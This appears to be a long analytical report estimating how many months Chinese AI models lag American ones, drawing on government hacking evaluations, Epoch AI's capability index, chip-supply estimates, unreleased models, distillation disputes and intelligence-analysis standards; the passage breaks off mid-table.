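The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July gave raw results but no estimate of the lag in months. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the best American models averaged 76.2 per cent. The testers did not name those models, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The benchmark has 41 tasks, each built around a real flaw in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The top result on a task is to make the target run any code the attacker chooses. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 did this on none of the 41 tasks, while the American models did it on an average of 20.

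In UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had done so in six and seven.

These are large differences, but the testers ran only a small selection of tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. Kimi K3's combined hacking score came from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than other models' scores, which drew on more kinds of tasks.

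By December the latest Kimi model, K3.1 Pro, could do much more. It did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three of the new simulated networks that UK AISI had built with stronger defences. On one of the networks, K3.1 Pro finished three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 finished two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026), but a difference of one attempt in ten means very little. UK AISI judges that the gap "has broadly held" since July.

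Neither model finished UK AISI's hardest network. Kovacs (2026) reported on 2 December, in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had already beaten the hardest one the institute had built. A test that tells the best models apart in the autumn may be too easy for all of them by the spring, so it is hard to track the lag over several years with the same tests.

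### Epoch AI's index and the conversion to months

Epoch AI also uses Item Response Theory for its index, but works with whole benchmark scores instead of individual questions. For each benchmark, it estimates a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply the score rises with ability. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The Chinese lag averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, but Epoch AI found that it ranged from four to fourteen months.

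Converting a gap in points to months can be misleading. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Edwards and Emberson found that open models were on average 8 points behind closed ones. At 14 points a year, that gap would be about seven months, not the four they report. The two figures probably differ because the best score rises in jumps. Just after a strong new model comes out, a follower can be many points behind it and still match the model that led a few weeks earlier.

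The rate of progress can change too. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 160 in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the record was above the earlier trend. The frontier had risen as much in five months as it used to rise in a year, so converting today's gap in points to months at the old rate overstates the lag.

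When the frontier is accelerating, it also matters whether the lag is measured backward or forward. scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will need to reach where the leader is now). For Kimi K3, the backward-looking gap on Epoch AI's index was about five months. But on the same index, scaling01 expected Chinese models to take about eleven months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Nearly all published lags are backward-looking, since those require no forecast, but a defence planner who wants to know how long an advantage will last needs the forward-looking number.

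Epoch AI's margins of error are also wider than CAISI's. It gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, a score between 148 and 159, a range equal to about nine months of progress at 14 points a year. This range overstates the uncertainty about the lag, because Epoch AI gives American models of the same period similarly lopsided ranges, which suggests that much of the error would shift both countries' scores in the same direction. Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method so that it can compare two models directly (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

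These sources disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI saw the lag in hacking narrow between 2025 and July 2026 and then hold steady. Edwards and Emberson found that the overall gap between open and closed models had grown from three months to four.

### Why 2.7 per cent tells us so little

Stanford HAI got its 2.7 per cent from Arena's user votes. In March 2026 the top American model had a rating of 1503 and the top Chinese model 1464. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.027.

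But the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary, because only the difference between two ratings affects the predicted vote. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave the predictions unchanged but reduce the American lead to 1.6 per cent, while subtracting 1,000 points would raise it to 8.4 per cent. Similarly, a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°.

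Arena's ratings, like CAISI's, use a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten, but Arena's odds are those of winning a vote. A 39-point lead multiplies them by 1.25, so the American model wins about 56 per cent of comparisons. This narrow lead comes from people who ask everyday questions and pick the answer they like, so it is weak evidence of how the models compare on tasks that are too hard for most models, or too hard for most voters to judge.

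In July, Kimi K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Kimi K3's poor hacking results came out a week later.

The falling percentages in the business press come from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the firm put the gap at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, and also cites rankings from LiveBench, a testing site. The "around 3 percent" in China Daily is the firm's later figure, from after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Percentages of test scores at least have a real zero, but a gap between them, like any score gap, can shrink without the lag getting shorter.

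### Objections to CAISI's estimates

Some of CAISI's tests are too easy to separate the best models. In July GLM-5.2 scored between 95 and 99 per cent on all three mathematics benchmarks, and on one of them it beat Anthropic's far stronger Mythos Preview. At that level a few badly worded questions can decide the order. CAISI's one-parameter model also assumes that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally well, an assumption Epoch AI's model does not make. CAISI defends its choice as simple and good at predicting results. The easy tests probably make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are, so this objection does little to support the view that eight months is too long.

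A related weakness is that the model assigns each AI system a single ability score. One score can't show that V4 is nearly level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics but far behind in hacking. CAISI partly addressed this in July by fitting a separate model for hacking, which gave GLM-5.2 a lag of about four months in hacking, compared with six overall.

The private tests cause more suspicion because outsiders cannot check the questions. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, and has not published it. A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* offered two explanations for V4's poor result: DeepSeek may have tuned its model to public tests, or the US government may be reporting that American models do best on tests only it can run. Jack Clark, who is hardly neutral as a co-founder of Anthropic, leans towards tuning as the explanation for another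 model, Kimi K3. In *Import AI 465*, he describes its brittleness as a sign of "benchmaxxing", meaning training aimed at benchmarks at the expense of general ability.

CAISI's table counts against both readings. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored almost the same as V4 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and the private PortBench. The two also tied on the hacking challenges, which are public. If V4's drop on PortBench proves that DeepSeek tuned it to public tests, then OpenAI must have done the same with GPT-5.4 mini. And a grader biased against China would have no reason to mark down an American model by the same amount. A simpler explanation is that PortBench and the hacking challenges are harder, and less capable models from either country do badly on them.

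Another complaint is that CAISI limits how many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) each model can use on a task, which equalizes the amount of text but not the cost. A 100-million-token attempt at UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4, so an attacker could make about seventy attempts with V4 for the price of one with Opus. On short tasks, UK AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, using its full set of 96 tasks, and the open models still matched the same closed ones. This suggests that the token limit didn't distort its comparisons of ability on those tasks, but it doesn't show what an attacker can do with a thousand dollars.

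Testers may also get lower scores from Chinese models than their developers would. Elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance, includes finding the right instructions, settings and supporting software. UK AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimates open models slightly because it made no special effort at elicitation. CAISI used the developers' recommended settings and checked that it could reproduce some of their published scores. It also used Z.ai's own instructions for the mathematics tests, without which GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower.

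Small differences in set-up can change a model's score. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's July assessment and 24 per cent in the joint report two weeks later, and the joint report does not explain the change. Both scores are far below the American models', but nobody has published an estimate of how many months the lag would shrink with better elicitation.

### CAISI's independence

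The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, also enforces the chip restrictions on China. CAISI's leadership has been unstable. On 13 August 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that one director had lost his job in April after four days and the next had resigned in July after three months. Khanna asked about reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing some of its assessments. He also objected that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on Chinese censorship and propaganda.

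The complaint about censorship can be checked against CAISI's evaluations. In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI reported that the model's answers in Chinese matched about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points. The GLM-5.2 assessment seven months later has no section on censorship.

Khanna, a political opponent of the administration, didn't dispute any of CAISI's capability scores, and he quoted its findings on Kimi K3 as grounds for concern. If officials did hold back some reports, though, the published ones may not be a fair sample. It is hard to say which way that would push the estimates, because an administration might prefer a long lag to take credit for American leadership or a short one to win support for tighter chip controls.

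The best evidence that CAISI's numbers are roughly right is that others get similar ones. UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short hacking tasks, and Epoch AI's earlier estimate of China's average lag was close to CAISI's eight months. These checks are not fully independent, since CAISI runs many of its tests with software that UK AISI developed and the two tested Kimi K3 together. No Chinese estimate has a comparable published method. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap was two to three months, or about one generation of models, but the newspaper did not say how he had worked it out.

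### What would settle the dispute

CAISI could resolve part of the argument with data it already has by recalculating the lag with each domain left out in turn. If the lag stayed between six and nine months, the choice of tests would matter less than DeepSeek's results suggest. If it fell to three months without the hacking and abstract reasoning tests, officials could stop quoting a single lag for all domains.

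To find out whether Chinese developers tune their models to public tests, someone would need to write new questions that match an existing public benchmark in subject and difficulty. A tuned model should do noticeably worse on the new questions than on the old ones. American models of similar ability would also need to answer both sets for comparison. PortBench can't be used to settle this because it differs from the public software tests in difficulty as well as secrecy.

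A joint test is needed to check whether the grader is biased. American and Chinese researchers could each write half the tasks and keep them secret until test day, and each developer could choose the set-up for its own model at several fixed budgets. If Chinese models were just as far behind on the Chinese half as on the American half, grader bias would be an unlikely explanation for the gap.

Forecasts can also test lag estimates, more slowly but without anyone's cooperation. scaling01's trend line for Chinese models reaches 161 on Epoch AI's index, the estimated level of Mythos Preview, between 28 December 2026 and 18 June 2027. If a Chinese model reached that score well before the end of 2026, that would suggest the trend line had overestimated the lag. If none has reached it by summer 2027, the estimated lag was probably too short.

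## Chips, unreleased models and copied outputs: what public tests leave out

CAISI, UK AISI and Epoch AI measure the lag between models that outsiders can test. A government planning for the next few years cares more about the lag between whole programmes, which also depends on how many chips each side has, what unreleased models its companies hold, and how much of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader. Outside analysts can estimate how many chips China has to within a factor of two. They know far less about unreleased models, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much copying has helped.

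### Counting China's chips

AI chips vary so much in speed that a raw count is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts convert them to H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed for sale in China, counts as 0.15 of an H100.

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria adds up four sources of compute to roughly the end of 2025.

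| Source | H100 equivalents | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' financial filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Indictments and press investigations |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Chinese companies' reports |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Known data-centre projects, tender documents |
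| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The range for the total runs roughly from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones. That would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. The low figures are 65,000, 258,500, 344,000 and 426,000 below the central ones. The square root of the sum of the squares of these gaps is about 610,000, which raises the low end to 2.2 million. The same calculation for the high figures gives about 4 million. The true uncertainty may be smaller still, since a company that can rent chips in Malaysia has less reason to smuggle them.

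Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, made a separate estimate based on the compute that China's models would need, and he too got about 2.8 million. The match is encouraging, but with ranges this wide it could be luck. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100 equivalents if the speech meant 16-bit arithmetic, a little below the 1.8 million that Zakaria counts inside China, but only 0.8 million if it meant 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 runs twice as fast.

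The smuggling figure depends mostly on how much smuggling goes undetected. In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz estimated it in two ways. She first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, about 280,000 H100 equivalents, and adjusted for doubtful and undetected cases to get about 530,000. For this adjustment she assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion, that investigators find about a quarter of the trade, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. Her second estimate, about 700,000, was based on the number of dealers in China's grey market and the size of their orders. Her combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

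China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

Rented chips are the largest item in Zakaria's table and the hardest to check. American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in foreign data centres, and the data centres' owners don't publish how much they rent to each customer. The essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calls this the main unknown in China's supply. Zakaria asked all four major American cloud companies, and none would tell him. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, which would resolve much of this uncertainty.

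### Huawei's output

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and the best recent estimate of its output, from Epoch AI, is based on how much memory the company could obtain. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor, and China cannot yet make much of it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026. Half of them would use a slower kind of memory that China makes in quantity. Another 430,000 would use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier, 240,000 would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 80,000 would use newly smuggled memory.

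Those 1.5 million chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output of computing power is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its share could stay around 1 per cent until 2028.

Other estimates start from the supply of dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Huawei's 910C and 950 chips each contain two. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* bases its estimate on the capacity of Chinese factories and Huawei's stock of dies made in Taiwan. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports that SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 chips for 2025, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure for that year.

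Estimates of Huawei's 2026 output are further apart than they look because some count dies and others count chips. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies the following year, including 600,000 finished 910C chips, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch AI's estimate. A later Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips supports the higher number. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic, estimating that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output.

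All these figures probably overstate Huawei's performance, because they use the speeds on the specification sheet and Huawei's software gets less of that speed out of its chips than Nvidia's does. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports JP Morgan's estimate that a Huawei chip takes about eight months to make from the start of the wafer, compared with three for similar chips in Taiwan. A January decision to expand production therefore adds few chips before September.

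### What satellites can see

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which a data centre has to remove with equipment that usually stands outdoors. An analyst can count the cooling units in satellite pictures, estimate how much heat they remove, infer the power supply, and divide that by the power each chip needs to get an approximate number of chips.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026, one building had cooling towers but no visible water vapour, and a crane still stood over it. By 12 May, cars were parked in front and the fans were turning, which shows up in the images as smears of colour. Another building was running by 18 August. Epoch AI then estimated the site's capacity at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest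 AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Satellite images can date a building to within a few weeks, but they don't show what is inside it. Epoch AI took the type of chip from company disclosures and other evidence, and assumed that the racks were about 76 per cent full, the figure reported for the district. The images also don't show whose models the chips are running. The 81,000 are less than 5 per cent of the compute that Zakaria counted inside China, and much of the rest is at sites nobody has examined so closely. For this reason, staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the known Chinese clusters as a lower bound.

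The method produces predictions that anyone with a satellite picture can check. For example, Epoch AI expects another building at Horinger to start operating around 22 December 2026.

### Five, ten or fourteen per cent

Published figures for China's share of world AI compute differ mainly because analysts count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled or rented chips, and the share of five American companies at over 70 per cent. In October, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where chips had ended up since 2022. It put the United States at 72 per cent and China at about 10 per cent, including chips China makes itself. Zakaria's figure for China, 2.8 million, is 14 per cent of a world total of 20 million.

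These estimates can be roughly reconciled. Zakaria counts 1.36 million H100 equivalents from legal imports and Chinese-made chips, or 7 per cent of the world total. Adding Juniewicz's figure of 660,000 smuggled chips raises the share to 10 per cent, and adding rented chips raises it to 15 per cent. The highest figure is the best measure of what Chinese developers can use, but it has to exclude rented chips to show what China could keep in a crisis.

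Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 per cent when measured in electricity, using the same Epoch AI database that gives 5 per cent for computing power. Chinese-owned chips evidently need about twice as much electricity as the world average for the same work. An analyst who looked only at power stations and substations would therefore overestimate China's computing power.

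### Why a compute ratio does not give a lag in months

It is tempting to turn the chip ratio into a lag. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If America has 7.2 times as much compute as China (72 per cent against 10), China should reach today's American level after

12 × ln(7.2) / ln(2.5) ≈ 26 months.

But the lag measured on tests is four to eight months. The same calculation gives a lag of five years between Grok 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking, because their training computation differed by a factor of a hundred. Yet the two models were about equally capable.

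The conversion fails partly because a national total is a poor guide to any one model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI compute goes to users other than frontier labs. A Chinese company could train a frontier model with a small part of China's chips if it could gather enough of them in one place. Training methods also improve and spread, so matching a level of capability takes less compute than reaching it first. H100 equivalents are also a poor measure for some jobs. The H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, but it has so much memory bandwidth that Zakaria thinks it arguably beats an H100 at running finished models.

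Compute is a better guide than public tests to what happens next, because it limits how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve. McGuire's case for chip controls rests on those limits. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

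To find out how much the chip ratio matters, analysts would need to know how much compute developers in both countries used to train individual models, with the final training run counted separately from the experiments before it. If Chinese companies kept matching six-month-old American models with a tenth of the compute, chip controls would be adding less to China's lag than their supporters hope.

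### Models that stay inside the company

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that many of their employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. Chinese companies may also hold models back. Public tests cover only released models, so the measured lag depends on how long each side waits before releasing a model.

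Suppose Northland's leading company builds a model with some level of ability in January, and Southland's company reaches that level in September. The programmes are eight months apart. The measured lag is

lag between programmes + Southland's delay − Northland's delay.

| Northland's delay (months) | Southland's delay (months) | Lag between programmes | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
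| 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 12 |

If American and Chinese companies wait equally long before releasing their models, the delays don't affect the measured gap. If American companies wait three months longer, UK AISI's July estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in hacking becomes seven to ten months between programmes. If Chinese companies wait longer, the true lag is shorter than the measured one. The Axios report makes it more likely that American companies wait longer, but there is no comparable reporting from inside Moonshot or DeepSeek, and the lack of it is poor evidence that Chinese companies aren't holding models back.

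Changes in the delay can also create a false trend. If American companies went from holding models for two months before release to holding them for five, China would seem to gain three months without speeding up. Government action can also lengthen the delay. Chiacu reported for Reuters that in June 2026 the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models over security concerns. The federal pre-approval of new models that Axios described in July would lengthen American delays further. America would then seem to be losing ground on public tests, even if research inside the companies continued at full speed.

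A long delay before release costs a company revenue, but the company can still use the model to write code and run experiments for the next one. An unreleased model may therefore increase the lag between programmes before any outsider has tested it.

American companies could answer their half of the question by recording the date each model first reached a given score on a fixed test, and letting CAISI publish the dates after the model's release. For China, outsiders would need the same information from Chinese developers, or intelligence from inside those companies.

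### How one model learns from another

A developer who wants to distil a rival's model opens accounts with the rival and sends the model questions in areas where the developer's own model is weak. The developer throws out the bad answers, sometimes using the stronger model to grade them, and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. Training adjusts the weaker model's parameters to raise p(y | x), the probability it assigns to the stronger model's answer y given the question x.

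Distillation replaces only part of the training, as McGuire argues, because developers build a model in two stages. They first pre-train it on trillions of tokens of text, which takes a lot of compute, and then post-train it to answer questions, write software and use tools. Copied answers are most useful in post-training. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused Moonshot of collecting over 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each yielded 5,000 tokens, the total would be 17 billion, under 2 per cent of one trillion. Those tokens would be unusually valuable, but they couldn't replace pre-training. Zvi Mowshowitz's assessment of Kimi K3 fits this account. In *On Kimi K3*, he called the model "somewhat distilled" and judged it closer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training.

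In a memo to the House committee on China on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to extract its models' abilities, according to *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026). This is testimony by Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. It also cites figures that Anthropic published eleven days after the memo. Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed 13 million of the exchanges to the Chinese company MiniMax. It said it had traced Moonshot's accounts through data attached to the requests, which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders can't verify it.

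The White House made the same charge in April in a memorandum known as NSTM-4, in which Kratsios wrote that distillation also let foreign companies strip out a model's security protections. CNN (2026) reported that the administration promised to share information about distillation attempts with American AI companies. The State Department argued in a cable the same month that distilled models match the originals "on select benchmarks" but not in full performance. If that is right, public tests make the lag look shorter than it is.

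### The case against Kimi K3

On 22 July, six days after Kimi K3 came out, Kratsios wrote that the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Chris McGuire and others have since repeated this as a statement that Moonshot trained K3 on the Thai chips, but Kratsios said only "likely" and did not say which models.

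He published no evidence for either claim. Moonshot plausibly had such chips, because K3 is so large that it needs GB200 or GB300 systems to run well, at $4 million to $6 million a rack, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. But running a model is different from training it, and Moonshot could have rented the systems. Whether it rented or owned them matters legally, because American rules generally permit renting abroad. It also matters for the compute estimates. Zakaria doubted that Chinese companies could use rented foreign chips for large training runs, because of delays in sending data back and forth. If K3 was trained in Thailand, those chips, the largest category of compute in his estimate, are more useful to China than he thought.

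This claim may be settled fairly soon. Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the Commerce Department bureau that enforces chip controls is formally investigating whether Chinese companies such as Moonshot have access to advanced American chips. Sales records could show who bought the servers, and the data centre's logs could show what ran on them and when.

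The public evidence for distillation is mostly circumstantial. K3 often calls itself Claude when talking to users, and CFR's McGuire points to similarities between its language and Fable's. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, sometimes called itself Claude too. But the internet contains a lot of text written by Claude, and a model could pick up the name and some of the style from there. According to Axios, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Bloomberg that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

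Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports the sarcastic reply of Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot. He said that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so his company must have done its research, distillation, training and release in 15 days, which deserved a Guinness record. But customers had been able to use Fable before July, since the US government had withdrawn it about a month before K3's launch. Xia's argument is a good answer to the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable from start to finish. It doesn't rule out that Moonshot added Fable's answers in the last weeks of post-training, or that it had been learning from older Claude models for months, as Anthropic had already alleged.

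Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that independent researchers also complained about the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

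The ministry has a point about American companies. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, and that the maker of the coding tool Cursor has acknowledged building a leading product on K2.5. But Moonshot gives K2.5 away, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid rivals to train on their outputs. The comparison therefore shows that distillation is common, but not that Moonshot had permission.

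Because K3's weights are public, researchers could test the charge of copying without Moonshot's help. They would need Fable answers that had never appeared online, and equally good answers from other models. If K3 gave Fable's answers much higher probabilities than the other answers, and models with no access to Fable did not, that would be strong evidence of copying. Anthropic could also publish the dates and contents of the suspicious requests.

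### Whether a copier can overtake

A model trained only to imitate another will generally do no better than the original, but serious developers all do more than imitate. They can keep only the original's correct answers, so that their model trains on more accurate answers than the original gives on average. They can train it on one rival's programming answers and another's mathematics answers. They can also train it by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, which doesn't require another model's outputs. Whatever data Kimi K3 was trained on, its win over Fable 5 in front-end coding shows that a follower can pass the leader in one field. To pass the leader in every field, a follower would need to do much more of its own research and training, which its shortage of chips would limit.

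Mahmood thinks copying explains why Chinese models have stayed a few months behind for so long, since independent innovation would be unlikely to produce such a steady pattern. The lag was less steady than he suggests, ranging from four to fourteen months between 2023 and 2025. Published research and the movement of engineers between companies could also keep a follower close. Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

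That unknown determines what would happen if American companies stopped releasing their best models. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and the follower would gain 10 without anything new to copy. The lag would then grow by 12 × (1 − 10/14), or about 3.4 months, every year. If the follower gained only 7 points, the lag would grow by six months a year, and if it gained 14, the lag wouldn't grow. In all three cases, public tests would show the follower catching up with the best public American model, which would no longer be improving. Newspapers could then report parity even if the real lag was growing.

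When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of industrial-scale copying*. This suggests that at least one Chinese company values new releases highly. A company that can switch so fast could also switch to OpenAI or Google, so an American company would achieve little by withdrawing its models alone.

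Hacking offers a partial test of how much Chinese companies rely on copied outputs, because Anthropic already blocks requests for advanced hacking help. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have done so well on general tests and so badly at exploiting software flaws because Moonshot could copy Claude's programming but not its hacking. The idea is reasonable, but other results count against it. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, the opposite of what blocked outputs should cause. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about four months behind Claude Mythos 5 on UK AISI's simulated networks. Either Chinese companies got around the blocks, or ordinary programming skill carries over into hacking, or the companies needed less help than their accusers think.

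Researchers could separate these explanations by post-training two copies of an open-weight model with the same compute, one with a frontier model's answers (used with its developer's permission) and one without. The difference between the two copies, in months of progress, would be a first estimate of how much copying helps. Repeating the experiment without the answers about hacking would show how much of its lead a leader protects by blocking them.

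## How intelligence agencies assess a rival's AI programme

Intelligence agencies can look for facts that outside testers cannot get, such as which models Moonshot and DeepSeek have trained but not released, or what ran on the servers in Thailand. Whether American agencies have found any of this is classified. In their public assessments of 2025 and 2026, they treated China as a serious competitor in AI but did not say how many months behind it was.

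Much more is public about how the agencies work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the rest of the US intelligence community, and publishes the rules their analysts have to follow. Those rules help outsiders judge how strong a claim the agencies are making when they publish a sentence about China's AI.

### Questions and sources

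An estimate begins with a question from policymakers. The President sets the broad priorities, and the agencies use the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, a secret ranking of subjects, to decide where to put their effort. The government requested $81.9 billion for its main intelligence programme in fiscal year 2027, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). But the breakdown is in a classified annex, so the public can't tell how much is for studying Chinese AI.

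A broad question tends to get a vague answer. The answer to "How far behind is China?" is different for hacking than for building web pages. An agency could learn more from a narrower question, such as "What is the most capable model that a Chinese company has trained but not released, and how well can it attack a computer network?"

The agencies then collect evidence from several kinds of source, each with its own weakness.

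| Source | What it could reveal about a Chinese developer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Open sources (papers, job adverts, tender documents) | Research plans, hiring, chip purchases | Companies exaggerate to impress investors |
| Satellite imagery | New data centres and their cooling equipment | It doesn't show whose models the chips run |
| Intercepted messages | Training schedules, internal test scores | People boast, speak guardedly or plant false messages |
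| Human sources | Unreleased models, managers' plans | An informant may know little or want something |
| American companies | Suspicious accounts, chip sales | The company may gain from a particular answer |

Outsiders don't know whether any American agency has an informant or an intercept inside a Chinese AI company. *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age*, a January 2025 memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, describes clandestine collection as "lacking" on many economic and technological subjects and says private researchers were ahead of the agencies on some of them, including China's chip production. The best public estimates of Huawei's chip output come from private groups such as Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis, though the agencies could have better secret ones.

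### Likelihood and confidence

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, governs how analysts turn this evidence into judgements. It requires them to separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, consider other explanations, and name developments that would change their minds.

Suppose an agency in Northland intercepts a message in which a manager at Southland's leading AI company writes that its new model "beats everything in Northland". The agency judges from this evidence that Southland has probably trained a model at the frontier. In doing so, it assumes that the manager has seen fair test results and is telling the truth. But he might be exaggerating to please his boss, or Southland's government might have planted the message. The agency would have more reason to believe him if the company started renting far more chips to serve customers.

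"Probably" has a fixed meaning here. The directive gives analysts two sets of words for likelihood and attaches the same percentages to both.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
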